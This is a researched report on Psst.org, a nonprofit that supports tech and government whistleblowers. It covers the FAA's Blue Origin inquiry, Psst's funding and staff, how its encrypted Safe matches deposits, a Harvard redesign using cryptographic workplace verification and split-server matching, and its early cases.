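Emails that CNN obtained suggest that this outcome did not exonerate Blue Origin. FAA investigators had not spoken to any of the engineers who signed anonymously. They also could not go to Blue Origin for documents or interviews, because Congress had limited the agency's powers over commercial spaceflight while the industry matured. They therefore depended on volunteers, and no technical expert came forward. The investigators told Abrams that they "could not substantiate" the concerns because they had been unable to look into them in depth. They called the lack of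 any federal whistleblower law for commercial space workers "an enormous factor".

Abrams had spent weeks trying to persuade more than a dozen current and former employees to help. One engineer planned to send the FAA an anonymous written statement, then withdrew, fearing that someone could trace it, and told her they hoped other people would speak up. The first-mover problem had returned, even though 21 people had already spoken together. Signing anonymously as a group protected the others from their employer, which could threaten only Abrams by name. In the week before publication, it warned her that she would owe thousands of dollars in severance pay as well as legal fees. But anonymity also left investigators with nobody to question, and each engineer who helped them would have to take a new risk alone.

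A lawyer could, in principle, have collected the engineers' documents and passed them to the FAA without names. That might have helped some of them, but on a small team the technical details can identify the author, which seems to be what worried the engineer who withdrew. A lawyer also could not have given the FAA the power to demand records from Blue Origin.

Others wanted Congress to close the legal gap. On September 9, 2022, Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer who later joined Psst's board, and a co-author argued in Fortune (2022) that an engineer who knew of a fault in a rocket engine still had no safe way to report it. Three days later, an engine nozzle on a New Shepard rocket failed in flight, and the capsule escaped and landed safely. The FAA (2023) traced the failure to higher than expected engine temperatures and required 21 corrective actions, including organizational changes. Those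 organizational changes lend the letter a little support, but its authors had warned mainly about schedules and overstretched teams, which the FAA did not name as the cause.

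## How was Psst set up and launched across the US and Europe?

Psst opened its Safe on January 20, 2025, four months after the founders set up the organization and about five weeks later than planned. In a late 2024 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors can back charitable projects, Psst had promised a beta version in mid-December, followed by testing. Testing may account for the delay, but Psst also timed the launch to coincide with Donald Trump's second inauguration, according to TIME.

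That helped Psst get attention. Elon Musk was threatening to remove suspected leakers from government, and Scorah told CJR, "We're probably going to be quite busy in the next four years." But it was an awkward choice for an organization that calls itself nonpartisan. A civil servant who had voted for Trump and then saw something wrong at work might have wondered whether Psst was for people like them.

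### Money

The Manifund request lists $400,000 from a single grant, credited to the "Silicon Valley Community Fund", and $16,000 from individuals. Psst wanted more money to build a second version of the Safe and to advertise it on podcasts and at conferences. In February 2025 the founders gave CJR the same two sources but declined to name the individuals. Six months later Petras told Jones that the money came from a private tech foundation and individual donors.

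These descriptions don't quite match, because CJR calls the fund a prominent regional charity. Petras may have been loosely describing the same grant, or a newer one. She may also have meant a donor behind the grant, since community funds often pass on money from wealthy donors. Who the main backer is matters more at Psst than at most charities, because tech workers would want to know that nobody with a stake in their employer is paying for the lawyers.

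Psst's US tax return for 2024 shows far less money. Siviq's *Psstorg Incorporated*, a page on a site that republishes nonprofit filings, lists $89,500 in revenue for that year. The return records only $19,500 of this as gifts and grants, and the other $70,000 as program service revenue, a category normally used for fees. Psst charges its clients nothing, so somebody may have entered grant money on the wrong line.

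Psst used cash accounting, which counts money when it arrives, so the rest of the gap could mean that most of the $400,000 came in 2025. Another charity may also have held the grant for Psst at first, as often happens with new nonprofits. The return doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

Psst spent $53,826 in 2024, of which $45,635 went to independent contractors. The three founders each reported working 40 hours a week for no salary. Even if all of the $416,000 arrived, it was less than half of what The Signals Network spends in a year and would have covered five modest salaries for about a year.

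### People and places

Psst had no executive director at the start. AIWI lists Gibson as legal director, Scorah as director of storytelling and Petras as principal officer. The tax return lists Scorah as president, Petras as treasurer and Gibson as secretary.

Petras had experience building nonprofits. Her biography on the website of Back Channel, a later project, describes her as a founding board member and director of Translators Without Borders, which provides translation for aid work, and of the H2H Network, whose members supply services to humanitarian agencies. Petras, Gibson and Psst's staff attorney, Kristin Brown, all came to Psst from The Signals Network. Brown had earlier co-founded a group that helps student survivors of sexual assault file complaints against universities. Psst's criticism of how whistleblowers are usually supported therefore came largely from people who had done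 that work themselves.

The first board consisted of Mary Inman, Mark MacGann and Ed Pierson. Inman has represented whistleblowers for 30 years, mostly under US reward programs, and spent three of those years in London. MacGann and Pierson had been whistleblowers. None of the three had made a career at an AI company. Psst's staff page now also lists Kelly Richmond Pope, an accountant and fraud expert, as a founding board member, but AIWI's description of the board mentions only the other three, so she may have joined later.

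By August 2025 Psst had five employees, according to Jones. It recruits legal fellows for a year at a time but doesn't pay them, so they need funding from a university, law firm or other institution.

According to an advertisement for the 2026–27 fellowship, Psst has "a virtual office with staff spread between Europe and the US", with Gibson in the UK and the other two founders in Washington and New York. The charity is a US corporation based in Baltimore.

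Psst seems to have staff in Europe but no separate legal entity there. On its 2024 tax return, Psst answered "no" to questions about a foreign office, a foreign bank account and any related organization under its control. The return covers only the period to December 31, 2024, so Psst could have registered a European entity since then, but its staff page doesn't mention one.

Psst takes UK cases, but according to AIWI its lawyers are licensed in California, New York and Washington. A worker in London could get help from Gibson with strategy and the press, but would presumably need an outside lawyer for advice on English law. GIJN noted that the service was available only in English, which is an obstacle in much of Europe.

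### What happens to a deposit

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a memo suggesting that her employer skipped a safety test, and she opens the Safe on her work laptop. Psst warns her on the opening screen that her employer may already have logged the visit, and advises her to leave, clear her browser's cache and return on a personal device with no work software on it. It also recommends the Tor Browser, which makes her connection harder to trace.

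That evening she comes back on her own phone and has three options:

- send her account to Psst's lawyers immediately
- keep it encrypted unless it matches another deposit
- store a private, dated note that nobody else can read

GIJN reported that the private-note option was not yet working. Dana decides to wait for a match. By choosing either option that involves a lawyer, she confirms that she is seeking legal advice, and Psst treats her deposit as privileged on that basis. A person who only stores a note doesn't confirm this, so their claim to privilege looks weaker, although Psst's website describes the whole Safe as protected.

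Dana then picks her employer and the type of concern from drop-down lists, adds her department if she wants to, and writes her account. She also leaves a contact detail, preferably a Signal account or an encrypted email address. She can't upload a large archive, because the Safe does not accept document dumps.

At this stage Psst's lawyers compare only the labels, by hand. If someone on the product team makes a deposit with the same labels four months later, a lawyer decrypts both accounts to check that they concern the same problem, then contacts each person separately. Neither learns the other's name or what the other wrote, and either can stop there. If both agree, Psst puts them in touch.

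They might then go to a regulator, a congressional committee or a court. Scorah told CJR that if they prefer the press, Psst approaches a reporter who specializes in the subject once the story is "a little bit farther along than just another tip in the wild". If Psst knows that a reporter is already investigating, it may try to connect them with that reporter.

Psst's descriptions differ on when Dana consents to lawyers reading her information. On its website, Psst says workers can choose after a match whether to have their information decrypted and sent to the lawyers. In the Safe, they agree to this in advance, and a lawyer opens the deposit before calling them. Many depositors won't care, but the difference could matter to someone whose account would immediately identify them.

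Gibson told GIJN that she and her colleagues had loosely modeled the Safe on Callisto Vault, an encrypted tool for students who have experienced sexual assault. Callisto matches reports that give the same unique identifier for a perpetrator. Matching is harder for Psst because a bad decision inside a company has no such identifier. Dana might file the skipped test under AI safety while her colleague calls it fraud, and a lawyer comparing labels could miss the connection. With broader labels, lawyers would find more of these connections but also open more unrelated accounts.

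### Weak points of the first version

Psst built the first Safe on Hush Line, which the nonprofit Science & Design had created as a simple way for sources to reach journalists and lawyers. TIME pointed out several weaknesses at the launch. Although the Safe is end-to-end encrypted, a lawyer has access to the decryption key, and an opponent could sue Psst to get it. The Safe also runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly more vulnerable than an app like Signal, because users have to trust the server that hosts the page and hope that nobody has compromised their browser. Messages travel only one way, so any follow-up conversation has to happen elsewhere.

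Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, acknowledged these tradeoffs but told TIME that the tool met an important need. Gibson also accepted them but said the status quo is even riskier. Her point holds for a worker who would otherwise email a reporter from the office, but someone who would otherwise call a lawyer on Signal gains less from the Safe, mainly the chance of a match.

### The Harvard redesign

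In 2025 Psst worked on a new version with the Applied Social Media Lab, part of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The lab wanted depositors to be able to prove where they work without revealing who they are, and it wanted reports to be matched without a person reading them. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* summarizes the tools, and Trapp, an engineer on the project, explains how they work.

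The simplest way for Dana to prove where she works is to email herself a shopping list. The tool generates a random list of groceries, which she sends from her work account to her personal one. Her employer's mail server adds a cryptographic signature, as most mail servers do to combat spam. She then uploads the email, and the tool checks that the signature is genuine and that the list is the one it gave her. This proves that she controls an account at the company, while anyone reading her work email sees only a grocery list.

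Another prototype, a browser extension, proves that a site such as LinkedIn has already verified the user's work address, without revealing the user's name or full address. It also works for former employees who verified the address before they left.

The lab also tried using the company's own network as evidence. A worker connects from the office, and the software disguises the connection as a visit to a large, ordinary website. Psst's server recognizes the company's internet address and issues a signed token, which the worker can use later. The method doesn't suit small companies without recognizable addresses, and visitors may be on the network too. Trapp thinks the risk of impostors is fairly low at big tech companies and government agencies, and expects lawyers or journalists to filter out false reports.

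The network and shopping-list methods both require workers to use their employer's systems, against the Safe's usual advice. The disguises should fool someone watching the network or the mailbox, but monitoring software on a work laptop could still record what the worker does. None of the methods would stop an employer from asking a loyal manager to make a fake deposit, because the manager works there and would pass every check. If the deposit produced a match, the lawyers' call would reveal that someone else had complained, and on a small team that might be enough to start a search.

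The lab designed the Rendezvous Protocol to match reports. Dana's device encrypts her report so that only the intended recipient, such as Psst, can read it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organizations. With five servers and a quorum of three, for example, rebuilding the report would take any three fragments. The servers keep their fragments until enough people have filed reports with the same company and issue labels, then release them to Psst, which reassembles and decrypts the reports. A single dishonest server cannot expose a report early or block its release.

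This would greatly reduce the problem with the decryption key. A court could still order Psst to hand over its key, but the key would be useless without the fragments. An opponent would also have to pursue several server operators, which would be harder if they were in different countries.

The lab also explored trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer's processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Matching software could run inside one, and a depositor's device could check which program was running before sending anything. Users would have to trust the chip makers, some of which have a history of security flaws, so Trapp suggests combining chips from several vendors with the Rendezvous Protocol.

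Sealed hardware might also help with the problem of mismatched labels. At the launch, Gibson told TIME that she had sketched a version in which a closed large language model would match the accounts, "to remove me from the process". The model could match an account labelled "AI safety" with one labelled "fraud" if both described the same skipped test, but it would have to read them both. A sealed processor would let it do so without exposing the accounts to Psst's staff. Psst has since advertised a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next Safe with this kind of hardware.

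The work has taken longer than the founders hoped. In their Manifund request, they promised the second version for early 2025, but Psst's employees were still doing the matching that August. The Safe's instructions still describe manual matching, with an automated system promised for the next version.

### Early cases

Most of the cases listed on Psst's website were already public when the Safe opened, so they cannot have begun with a deposit there. One of these was the Microsoft case, which GIJN calls Psst's first. The Atlantic published the story.

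Former employees of The Knot, a wedding-planning website, alleged that the company had cheated its advertisers for years and silenced staff who objected. PetaPixel's *The Knot 'Swindles' Advertisers and Mistreats Workers, Ex-Employees Say* (2023) covered the allegations fourteen months before Psst was founded. Three of the former employees, Davidson, LaFera and Elley, also published their own account through Lioness, *Behind its pretty facade, wedding site The Knot hides a dark side*, which described fraud and retaliation against the women who reported it. Psst later republished their account and says it helped them when The New Yorker profiled them. Scorah's earlier work probably explains Psst's connection to the case.

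Psst also supported a man who had infiltrated two American militias and told ProPublica what he found. ProPublica published the article on January 4, 2025, sixteen days before the Safe opened. The man was not an insider in tech or government, so Psst was evidently willing to help people outside its usual fields. It offered him free legal, security and psychological support, and set up a fundraising page with a goal of $10,000 to help him move between safe houses and change his identity.

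Attaullah Baig's case is the only named one that could have come through the Safe. He sued Meta and several of its executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, in a California federal court in September 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*). Baig alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were hijacking 100,000 accounts a day. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* identifies Gibson as one of his attorneys.

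GIJN mentions Baig's disclosure right after giving the totals for all requests and for deposits in the Safe, and its wording could refer to either. Even if he used the Safe, it was not mainly meant for people like him, because he had run security for all of WhatsApp, had a broad view of the problem, and could invoke the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. The match Gibson mentioned to GIJN is better evidence that the Safe can work as its founders intended, but she could not give any details.

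### Changes in 2026

On February 27, 2026, Psst named Gibson its executive director. The announcement, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director*, credits all three founders with creating Psst and includes a statement from Inman, who was by then chair of the board. It does not describe any new role for Scorah or Petras.

Psst's staff page, which introduces a legal fellow for summer 2026, lists Gibson as executive director and Scorah as a director but leaves out Petras. Petras signed the tax return as treasurer in November 2025, so her role probably changed after that. Scorah and Petras also co-founded Back Channel, which aims to connect groups working on AI accountability. Tech Policy Press' author biography *Amber Scorah* says she "previously" co-founded Psst, which may mean only that Psst came first. Founders often start a second project,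 so none of this is evidence of a falling-out.

Back Channel is still recruiting its early members. It plans a shared, AI-powered database of what accountability groups have done and where the gaps are. Members would update it every quarter. Back Channel also wants to make private introductions and help funders find projects that several groups could run together.

This applies Psst's reasoning to organizations instead of employees. One of Back Channel's examples is a researcher who has a hypothesis about an AI company but no way to find the insider who could test it. Psst may know such insiders, but it has promised them confidentiality, so any introduction would need their consent.
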